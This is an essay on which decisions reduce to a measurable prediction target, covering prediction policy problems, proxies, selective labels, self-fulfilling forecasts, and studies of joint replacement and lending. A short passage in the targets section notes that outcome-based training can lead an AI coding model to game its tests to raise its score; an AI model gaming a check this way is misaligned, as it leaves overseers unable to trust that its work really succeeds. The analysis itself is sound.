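# Which tasks reduce to a measurable target before they are delegated to AI

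## When a decision can be replaced by a score

Many organisations now hand decisions to software that predicts one recorded outcome. A lender, for example, predicts each applicant's risk of default and lends to those whose risk is low enough. Companies that build AI systems similarly train them by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Both practices assume that the action with the best score is the one the decision-maker would choose after weighing everything that matters. This is true of some decisions, but in others the score is only one consideration, and the hard part is judging something the score doesn't measure.

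*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) starts with two toy decisions about rain. A policymaker facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and a commuter who sees clouds in the morning has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. A study of rainfall would help both, but the policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the commuter only needs to know how likely rain is. Accurate forecasts would be enough for the commuter, even if the forecaster had no idea why it rains.

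The difference shows up in a formula. Let $Y$ be the outcome (rain), let $X_0$ be the action (dancing, or carrying the umbrella), and let $\pi(X_0, Y)$ be the payoff function, the rule that says how good each action is, given how the world turns out. The gain from doing a little more of the action is then

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0} \;=\; \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) \;+\; \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

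The term $\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)$ is the direct effect of the action on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Its size depends on $Y$ (an umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance otherwise), so calculating it requires a prediction of $Y$. The remaining product is the action's effect on the payoff through the outcome. It multiplies how much the payoff changes with the outcome by how much the action changes the outcome. Estimating that second factor, $\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$, requires causal evidence, such as an experiment.

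Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so $\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0} = 0$. The product containing this derivative is also zero, and only the prediction term remains. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that dancing has no value in itself, so $\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0} = 0$ and only the causal term remains.

Suppose carrying the umbrella causes the commuter 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5. If the chance of rain is $p$, leaving the umbrella at home causes $5p$ units on average, so the commuter should carry it whenever $p$ is above one fifth. The decision now depends only on whether the forecast is above a threshold, so improving the forecast improves the decision. This is a clean reduction because the action with the best score is also the best action under the full payoff function, under the conditions of use. Machine learning suits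 such problems because the model only has to forecast well and need not describe causes correctly. For example, if a variable's estimated effect is 4, give or take 10, a forecaster does better to shrink the estimate towards zero than to use it unchanged.

The umbrella decision does rely on some causal knowledge, but everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry. That fact is part of $\pi$, which Kleinberg and colleagues take as known. Much of the dispute over how common umbrella problems are concerns whether anyone really knows $\pi$. Kleinberg and colleagues think such problems are common. They list bail, lending and health inspections, and work through hip and knee surgery in detail. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages on automated decisions and write that they found no problem where the best intervention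 could be identified without causal modelling. One of their examples is a student whom a model correctly flags as likely to drop out. If the student is about to move to another city, extra support will do little, while the same support would do far more for a student who is failing courses.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) treats many medical diagnosis and triage tasks as prediction problems, because a doctor's decision cannot change whether the patient already has the condition. This seems right for diagnosis, but it doesn't settle whether treatment is worth its risks. Someone must have answered that question, usually with clinical trials, before a score can replace the doctor's decision.

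### Prediction and judgment

How does a decision-maker come to know the payoff function? Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, build a theory around that question. Their decision-maker picks an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$. A forecast $s$ gives a probability distribution over states, $F(\theta \mid s)$, and the best action solves

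$$\max_{x}\int u(x,\theta)\,dF(\theta \mid s)$$

where $u(x,\theta)$ is the payoff. Better machine learning improves $F$. It does nothing to supply $u$. The three economists use "judgment" for the work of finding out $u$, and they assume that this work costs time and effort.

One example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank were certain that the payment was honest or fraudulent, the decision would be easy. But if there is, for example, a 3% chance of fraud, the bank has to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by letting a thief through. The same difficulty arises when a radiologist's software estimates that a mass in the liver is 66.6% likely to be benign, 33.3% likely to be malignant and 0.1% likely not to be there at all. Someone still has to decide how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

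In a simple model, a safe action always yields $S$, while a risky action yields either $R$, which is more than $S$, or $r$, which is less, depending on the state. A decision-maker who has done no judging only believes that, in any given state, the risky action yields $R$ with probability $v$. If $vR + (1-v)r$ is no more than $S$, they choose the safe action. A perfect forecast of the state doesn't change this choice, because the risky action's expected payoff is the same in every state. The forecast is valuable only to someone who has worked out in which states the risky action yields $R$. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements, each making the other more valuable, as long as judgment is not too difficult.

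Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper on jobs, that the whole decision can still be automated, provided somebody can specify the desired action for every prediction the machine might make. The bank can do this by setting a fraud threshold. It then exercises its judgment once, in advance, and the quality of every later decision depends on how well it chose the threshold.

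The weakest part of the theory is probably the assumption that judgment "is not a prediction problem" and that only people can do it. In the paper on jobs, the same economists describe driving systems that learn from recordings of human drivers what a person would do in each situation. Nobody wrote down a payoff function for those systems, but they picked up a rough one from the drivers' choices. Wang and colleagues call this automating judgment and warn that a model trained on biased human decisions will be biased too. So a machine can learn payoffs from examples as well as from rules, but the payoffs still come from people, whose choices may have been poor.

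### Meehl and the broken leg

Even when people make the judgment, a long line of evidence suggests that they should not make the forecast as well. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas given the same information, and found that the formulas were seldom worse and often better.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by adding up 0 or 1 for each of 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one went on to commit another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his score with two prison psychiatrists. The score was correct for 86% of the men it marked as safe to parole, against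 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists, and for 51% of those it marked as likely to violate parole, against 30% and 51%. Except against the 30%, the score's advantage was at most small. But the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score classified every man. Later reviews had similar results. In one that Recht cites, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), formulas were clearly ahead in 46% of 136 predictions, experts were ahead in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close.

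Recht thinks the result follows almost from the rules of the contest. Sort people into groups with identical recorded data $x$, and let $q_x$ be the share of a group for whom the outcome happens. Suppose a forecast $p$ costs $S(p,1)$ if the outcome happens and $S(p,0)$ if it does not. The best forecast for the group is whichever $p$ makes

$$q_x\,S(p,1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p,0)$$

as small as possible. With squared error as the cost, that is exactly $p = q_x$, the group's own rate. So once everyone agrees to use fixed data and to judge forecasts by their average, the ideal forecaster is a table of frequencies, provided that the future resembles the past. Recht calls the game rigged. That may be a little strong, since nothing in the algebra guarantees that adding up 21 yes-or-no answers will come anywhere near the ideal, or that trained psychiatrists will fall short of it. The studies had to show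 that. What the algebra does show is how much the agreement settles in advance. Meehl's finding concerns questions with a short list of possible answers, data that a machine can read, and success on average. For open-ended questions Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable.

Meehl also supplied the best-known exception. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it doesn't record injuries. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things. He proposed counting how often they are right when they overrule the table, and ignoring them if the table does better.

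Alur and colleagues ran a similar check on 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard formula for these cases, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine inputs. The researchers grouped patients with the same score and looked at whether doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still tracked which patients came to harm. The decisions did so at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for admission. Yet the formula alone was highly competitive with the doctors. A formula can therefore match experts on average even when the experts know something that it leaves out.

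### Targets, constructs and what the records leave out

The target is the recorded quantity a system predicts or maximises, such as default within two years. The construct is what the target stands for and the decision-maker cares about, such as creditworthiness. A target that differs from its construct is a proxy. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional US state, West Dakota, which grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations, making speeding a proxy for dangerous driving. The scheme also has an omitted payoff, which is something people value that the target leaves out. Families can no longer tell in advance when a child will be able to drive, so they cannot plan for a car or a move.

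Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people whom an earlier decision approved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there was no repayment to check when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have made.

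Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines optimise it. In the stock example, the colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

Outcome-based training rewards an AI system for its measured end result, whatever steps led there. For example, a developer might reward a coding model each time its program passes the tests, without looking at how the program does it. The system itself then optimises the measure, and it may search for ways to raise its score far more thoroughly than a person gaming a measure would.

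### Seven tests

The list below combines questions from economics, statistics, medicine and the theory of legitimacy. No single source contains all of it, and whether it sorts decisions well remains to be tested on the cases. Its closest forerunner is a list of seven flaws that Wang and colleagues applied to eight systems, chosen for their high stakes and wide use. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, 56 out of 56. This is a serious charge against those eight systems, but also a reason for some caution about such lists. A list that every system fails cannot separate decisions that need only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella, from those that depend on what an action causes, such as whether to hold a rain dance. One flaw on their list, the poor accuracy of many forecasts about people's lives, has no separate test here because a bad forecast is less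 useful but doesn't change which kind of decision it is.

1. *Objective.* Do the people concerned agree on the aims, and does the target include all the aims that matter? Kleinberg and colleagues assume a known payoff function, and Agrawal and colleagues describe what it costs to get one. West Dakota fails here even if its accident forecasts are perfect, because the value of being able to plan never enters the score.

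2. *Measure.* Does the target track the construct, for every group? Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, take this question from validity theory, the part of social science that asks whether a test measures what its users think it measures. They turn it into questions for developers to answer about whether the predictive task is legitimate at all. The words "for every group" matter because a target can be about right overall and badly wrong for some people. Arrests stand in for crimes, for instance, and police do not arrest all offenders at the same rate.

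3. *Effect.* Does acting leave the outcome unchanged, or has someone measured what acting does? This is the causal term of the formula. A lender who charges more to a borrower with a high predicted risk may make default likelier by doing so. Past actions also distort the data: Wang and colleagues mention a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they did well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a paper that came out of a 2024 workshop, draws the practical conclusion. According to a blog summary, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), its position is that bringing in such a system is a change of policy, and that officials should evaluate it as one, against the way the office would have decided without it.

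4. *Observation.* Does the outcome come to light soon enough, and for the options nobody took as well? D'Amour, explaining work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that uncertainty about a lending system grows in proportion to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the system would accept. They might all repay or all default. So the records are least informative about a new system exactly where it would change something. The errors also fall on different people. A bad loan shows up in the lender's accounts, while the good borrower who never got a loan leaves no trace.

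A model trained only on cases that people chose to test can fail on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only an invasive test confirms that diagnosis, so the models learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among those patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than chance. This is probably because doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else, such as the symptoms, worries them. Normal-looking ECGs are therefore linked to disease more often among tested patients than among patients in general, and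 the models learned that link. The two ranges are not strictly comparable because the outcome used for untested patients had to be different, namely serious heart events within 30 days. But models trained only on types of heart attack that do show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, which suggests that the different outcome does not explain the whole drop.

5. *Information.* Does the system receive what a good decider would use? This is the broken leg. It cuts both ways: where the recorded data do hold everything relevant, Meehl's evidence favours the formula, and an expert who overrules it will mostly add noise. Where they do not, the missing facts cause a second problem, which D'Amour points out. If loan officers relied on impressions that nobody wrote down, no statistical correction can fully recover what would have happened to the people they refused.

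6. *Pressure.* Does the score hold up when people, or the system itself, optimise it? In West Dakota families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve a child's score, which makes nobody a better driver. A real proposal ran into the same trouble. The LYFT score would have given donor kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of one, so the score gave people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys, and this was among the reasons for its rejection. Not every response to a score is gaming, of course. A teenager who slows down also gets a better score, and deserves it.

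7. *Reasons.* Does the decision-maker owe anyone a reason or a procedure, whatever the outcome? Wang and colleagues ask that people be able to learn why a system decided against them and to get mistakes corrected. They point to the Dutch welfare scandal, in which an automated system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) sets a more demanding standard: whoever supplies the advice must give a justification that convinces the people it serves, and must actively seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. Some reasons have nothing to do with forecasts in the first place. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, health workers were among the first to get them. They were at high risk, but Wang and colleagues argue that the priority was also something they had earned, after months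 of putting themselves in danger for others. A ranking by predicted risk of death, however accurate, would have had no place for that.

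## Hip and knee replacement: surgery as a prediction problem

Kleinberg and colleagues' most detailed example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. Every year about 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, have one of these operations, mostly because osteoarthritis has made the joint stiff and painful. The operation costs about $15,000, and recovery is painful and takes months. The benefit lasts for the rest of the patient's life, so a patient who dies soon afterwards goes through the pain for little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues call an operation futile if the patient dies within a year, and ask whether a model could have identified those patients in advance.

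In their formula, the outcome is how long the patient lives and the action is surgery. A forecast is enough only if surgery doesn't change how long people live. So they left out deaths in the first month (1.4% of patients), some of which the operation may have caused, and predicted deaths in the following eleven months (4.2%). They chose a one-year cutoff because earlier research had found that many patients were still disabled after six months but better after twelve.

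### The study and its figures

The data covered 98,090 Medicare patients who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to 65,395 of them and tested it on the other 32,695. The model used 3,305 variables from insurance claims made before the operation, such as age, illnesses, injuries and earlier use of health care. Deaths were heavily concentrated among the patients it ranked as riskiest.

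| Riskiest share of patients | Died in months 1–12 | Futile operations averted | Spending moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million |
| 2% | 42.2% | 3,844 | $58 million |
| 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million |
| 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million |
| 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | $185 million |
| 30% | 13.6% | 16,151 | $242 million |

The last two columns come from a simulation for the whole Medicare population. It reassigned the riskiest patients' operations to people who had repeatedly seen doctors about osteoarthritis and had received physical therapy or injections, but not a joint replacement. To be cautious, Kleinberg and colleagues drew these people from the middle of the risk range rather than the safest end. Replacing the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and move $158 million to other patients. By their count, it would also delay surgery for 38,533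 people who would have lived.

The paper's text gives a death rate of 56% for the riskiest 1% of patients, but its table gives 43.5%. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also puts a tenth of all futile operations in this group, which fits a death rate of 43.5% but not 56%. The text may have given the survival rate by mistake, since that would be close to 56%. The table's bottom rows are also odd. Together they imply that about 6% of the second-riskiest tenth died but about 10% of the third, and a good ranking should put the higher death rate in the riskier group.

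### Do all survivors benefit equally?

Even in the riskiest tenth, about three patients in four lived through the year. Whether operating on them was a mistake depends on the payoffs. Suppose the operation is worth $G$ to a patient who survives the year and does harm $L$, in money and pain, to one who does not. If the chance of death is $p$, operating is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L$$

For the riskiest tenth, $p$ is 0.242, so refusing surgery makes sense only if $L$ is more than three times $G$. For the riskiest 1%, $L$ only has to be 1.3 times $G$. The model doesn't estimate the ratio of $L$ to $G$. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a fixed budget, so that every operation refused to one patient goes to another. If all survivors gain equally, the operation should then go to the patient who is more likely to survive.

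The evidence for equal gains is that physical therapy, joint injections and visits to doctors for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This makes it less likely that the riskiest patients were also the ones in most pain. But it measures treatment before the operation, not how much the operation helps. It also compares averages, and two patients with the same risk of death may stand to gain very different amounts, which a surgeon choosing between them would want to know. The evidence therefore gives some support to the swap on average, but it doesn't show that risk of death is enough to decide who gets surgery.

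Some of the riskiest patients may also have had broken hips rather than arthritis. Surgeons replace hips for both reasons, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their data may include fractures. In the Swedish registry used for *Difference in early all-cause mortality among patients having hip arthroplasty*, 8.2% of fracture patients died within 30 days of a hip replacement, against 0.1% of patients with osteoarthritis. In the Danish data of *Mortality and revision risk after femoral neck fracture*, 28% of patients who received a new joint for a displaced hip fracture died within a year. At the Swedish rates, a group with one fracture patient in six would have roughly the 1.4% first-month death rate of the American sample. So many of the "futile" operations may have been on broken hips, which can't wait, and where even a few months of pain relief is worth having. However, fracture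 patients should have had fewer earlier visits for joint pain, and the riskiest patients did not have significantly fewer.

### The case that such problems are rare

Wang and colleagues answer this example in an appendix headed "Prediction policy problems are rare". They read the proposal as letting an algorithm decide who gets surgery, and they concede that their objection is "less strong" if it would only reallocate the operations of the riskiest 1%. Their best point is that survival is a poor proxy for benefit. A patient can live through the year with severe complications, and patients recover at different speeds. Patients also differ in whether they would accept a high risk of dying for the chance of walking without pain, and the model has no information about that preference. Of the seven tests, the example fails those for objective and measure, however accurate the forecast is.

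Some of their other points are weaker. They calculate that about four people would lose an operation for every futile one averted, and describe this as getting 80% of the decisions wrong. But the model only put those people in a group where about a quarter would die, so the survival of a patient with a 24% risk is not an error. The disagreement is about whether a 24% risk justifies making someone wait, which again depends on the ratio of $L$ to $G$. They also worry that patients eager for surgery would misreport their symptoms. That seems a modest risk when the inputs are insurance claims, since a doctor would have to bill for the false symptom.

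Their remaining objections matter more if the score can be used to refuse surgery. A patient could hardly contest a score calculated from 3,305 variables. Because patients of colour often receive worse care, ranking people by expected survival could also give more operations to people the health system already treats better.

Wang and colleagues base their claim that umbrella problems are rare in general on a review of 387 documents, which included news stories, papers from a machine learning conference and descriptions of modelling competitions. They found 47 possible cases of what they call predictive optimization, in which someone uses a machine learning prediction of a person's future to make a decision about that person. They closely examined eight, which cover pretrial release, child welfare, hiring, student dropout, lending, suicide prevention, extra medical care and life insurance.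 The evidence for the seven flaws varied in strength, and for the life insurance system it was partial or circumstantial on all seven.

The definition excludes traffic forecasts because they aren't about individuals. It would also exclude choosing which restaurants to inspect, which Kleinberg and colleagues list as an umbrella problem. The review is therefore good evidence about high-stakes decisions concerning people, but weak evidence about prediction problems as a whole. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) credits the umbrella idea with "several impactful analyses" in health policy, law and hiring. Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards, though they ask for less justification when little is at stake, as with travel advertisements. Their conclusion doesn't depend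 on how common umbrella problems are. Requiring justification in advance seems reasonable for a score that can deny someone a new hip.

### When an accurate forecast does harm

Refusing someone a hip replacement probably has little effect on whether they survive the year. When a treatment has a large effect on survival, a forecast used to decide who gets it can help bring about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those with the best chance of living another six months. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those are also the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

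In an invented example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The model learns survival rates of 60% and 40%, and the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Twenty more people in the fast group now die within six months. Yet the model's ranking score, where 0.5 is chance, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It ranks patients better because the groups' survival rates are now further apart, at 60% and 20%.

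A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model was working well. Conversely, if doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively and save many of them, the ranking gets worse because the model has helped. Wang and colleagues cite a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, claimed scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues take this as a failure of prediction, and it may well be one, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment can also cause such a drop, so the score alone can't show whether the model failed.

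Checking calibration would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% do survive. After the change only 20% of the fast group did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that calibration has a trap of its own, however. For patients with features $x$, let $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_f(x)$ be 1 if the hospital treats them before and after it adopts the model, and 0 if not. Let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ be their survival rates in the two periods, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be survival with and without treatment. Then

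$$\mu_f(x)-\mu_0(x) = \big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(P(Y_1{=}1\mid x)-P(Y_0{=}1\mid x)\big)$$

The change in survival is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. For the fast group this is $-1 \times 0.2$, which gives the 20 extra deaths. If the model is calibrated in both periods, the change in survival must be zero for every group. So either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or it changed a treatment that made no difference to survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

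This conclusion goes a little too far, because it counts only the predicted outcome. Suppose the hospital had stopped treating the slow group. Survival would stay the same and the model would stay calibrated, but 100 people would be spared the side effects. A rain forecast is also useful even though carrying umbrellas doesn't change its calibration. So lasting calibration shows that a model is useless only when the decision was meant to change the predicted outcome. In the joint replacement case, the aim is to avoid wasted operations, so one would hope to see lasting calibration. Even there, surgery may have some effect on survival. *Associations Between Common Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Treatments and All-Cause Mortality* includes two studies in which patients died at about 0.8 times the general population's rate after a hip replacement for osteoarthritis. Surgeons' choice of fitter patients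 may explain much of that gap, but if surgery causes part of it, the operation has a benefit that the 2015 calculation leaves out.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) offers a more reassuring result, that acting on calibrated predictions does no worse on average than treating everyone or no one. It scores decisions by net benefit, which fixes in advance the value of treating someone who has the condition. Net benefit therefore assumes that the treatment's effect is known, and calibration can't reveal that effect. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a simple example where the forecast depends on the treatment's effect multiplied by the average past dose, measured from some reference level. An effect of 1 and an average dose of 1 give the same forecast as an effect of −1 and an average dose of −1, so the same perfectly calibrated model is compatible with a treatment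 that helps and one that harms.

Doctors' forecasts can fulfil themselves in the same way. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 1,431 patients who never woke after their hearts had stopped. They died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Small groups of specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. With a threshold of 5%, the first figure falls to 31.0%. The specialists made these estimates knowing that the patients had died. A model trained on the patients' records would learn that such patients die, even if some might have lived with continued treatment.

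*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that doctors lose information even when the patient would have died anyway, because nobody can tell those deaths from avoidable ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. Another is to learn from patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor forecast.

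### Using a predictor is a change of policy

Jon Kleinberg and Solon Barocas, who were on opposite sides of the argument about joint replacement, later worked together on *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu et al., 2023), which examines when a forecast helps someone choose an action. It uses the example of a college that wants to keep its students. Suppose students stay only if they have both free time and a grounding in calculus, a quarter of students lack each, independently, and the college can fix only one per student, at half of what keeping a student is worth. Of the students who are certain to leave, 43% lack only time, 43% lack only calculus and 14% lack both. Either kind of help would therefore keep 43% of them, less than the 50% needed to cover the cost, so the college should do nothing even though its forecast is perfect. A test that found the students who lacked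 only calculus would be worth having, although it would predict who will leave much less well.

They prove that, in their model, forecasting the outcome is the best guide to improving it only if a single action is decisive for everyone. This counts against another item on the 2015 list, which was to predict which young people are at highest risk and direct help to them. It doesn't refute the joint replacement example, because the aim there was never to lower the death rate.

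Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole institutions in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The paper's more than thirty authors include Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, but it allows for umbrella problems more than their earlier work did. It accepts that a forecast is enough when the payoffs are known and the action does not change the outcome. Deciding whether to prescribe a drug doesn't meet these conditions, because the doctor needs to know how the patient would do with and without it.

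The paper contrasts two ways of choosing whom to help. An agency can pick the people with the highest risk, $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, or those whom help would benefit most, $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X]$, where $Y(1)$ is a person's outcome with help and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it. These two measures can be unrelated. One US programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and job services. The predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that an agency may have good reasons to go by risk anyway, such as a duty to the worst off, but they want it to state those reasons openly.

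For joint replacement, the second rule would mean comparing each patient's pain and mobility with and without the operation, with survival as only one part of the comparison. Evaluators would also need to find out what surgeons do with the score, since they might ignore it. The best alternative might not require a better forecast. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite research in which, when help was very scarce, providing more of it usually did more good than targeting it better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare. A trial of the surgery score would have to follow patients whose surgery was delayed because of the score, and record their pain and how well they could walk.

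## Car loans and small-business loans

Deciding whether to make a loan is simpler than deciding whether to replace a hip. The lender is deciding on its own behalf, wants to make money, and has records of who repaid, so it can put figures on both payoffs. The joint replacement study could not do this.

Suppose a lender earns $1,200 when a borrower repays and loses $5,000 when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, lending pays on average when

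$$(1-p)\times 1200 \;>\; p\times 5000$$

If a lender earns $1,200 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, lending is profitable on average when the chance of default is below 1,200/6,200, or about 19%. At a 15% chance of default the lender makes $270 on average, and at 25% it loses $350. One default cancels the earnings from about four good loans, so a better forecast is worth a lot. If the terms of the loan are fixed and nothing else matters, the lender needs only the forecast to decide whether to lend.

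### A randomised comparison in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment at a large US car lender. At the end of 2012, the lender introduced software that could do an underwriter's whole job, including setting the interest rate. It then randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

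The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The software's default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Its loans also carried an annual interest rate 0.44 points higher. About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full scheduled term had passed, the profit gap was similar, at 2.5 points.

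The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that software did better on riskier loans and on those where default was hard to predict. This counts against a common defence of human underwriters, that they are most useful for people with poor credit histories or low incomes, whose circumstances may be misjudged by a formula.

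The gap was also wide where the underwriters' interests differed from the company's. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the study, explains that a car dealer sends the customer's application to several lenders and picks the best bid. Underwriters earn a monthly commission, and a low interest rate makes a bid more likely to win but the loan less profitable. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and human-underwritten loans clustered at that limit. Just below it, the software's loans had a default rate 8 points lower after three years, and its lead in profit grew to 7.5 points.

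So the underwriters and the software had different targets. Part of the 10.2% reflects what the commission scheme cost the company, and the company might have recovered some of it by paying people differently. The software's advantage on complex loans looks more like better forecasting, but this is hard to separate from the effect of the commission scheme, because an overly generous bid also costs the most on a risky loan.

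The company randomised applications, but the profit figures cover only the loans it won. Because the software bid higher rates, it may have won somewhat different customers. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, since the two sides won roughly equal numbers of loans and the profit gap was still 2.4 points after Jansen and colleagues adjusted for differences in the borrowers, cars and loans.

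### What loan officers learn from a conversation

A car loan comes with a standard file and a car that the lender can repossess. A small-business loan file may leave out more of what matters. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese lender whose loan officers made the decisions until 2020. Software made them alone from 2021 to the middle of 2023. Since then, the software has recommended terms and officers have made the final decision. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers to cover their defaults.

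The software draws on more than 20,000 variables. The officer adds a half-hour online meeting with the applicant, which can yield soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to record as data. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another wrote that a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within a month or two and money to start coming in afterward.

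Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, and they estimate that the software's terms would have produced 12,109. Officers contributed more when their notes mentioned family support, good business prospects or an explanation for a lawsuit. But they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. They did worse when the borrower came from their own home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and around public holidays. They did worst relative to the software with borrowers who also owed money elsewhere.

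Officers made about 9% more profit on average than the software's terms would have, but they approved about 27% more credit, at lower interest rates, so profit per yuan of credit was lower. If the company was short of money to lend, it might have done better with the software's terms. The comparison also depends heavily on assumptions, because the software would have refused 61% of these loans. Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent that money to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. The link between notes and profit also has another possible explanation. Officers had to justify their decisions in writing, so those who wanted to lend more may have written more.

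Experiments give firmer evidence that officers' judgment can add something to a score. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and rely on a machine-generated risk score. A randomly chosen half got more freedom to depart from the score. Chen and colleagues report that the extra discretion reduced credit risk on average.

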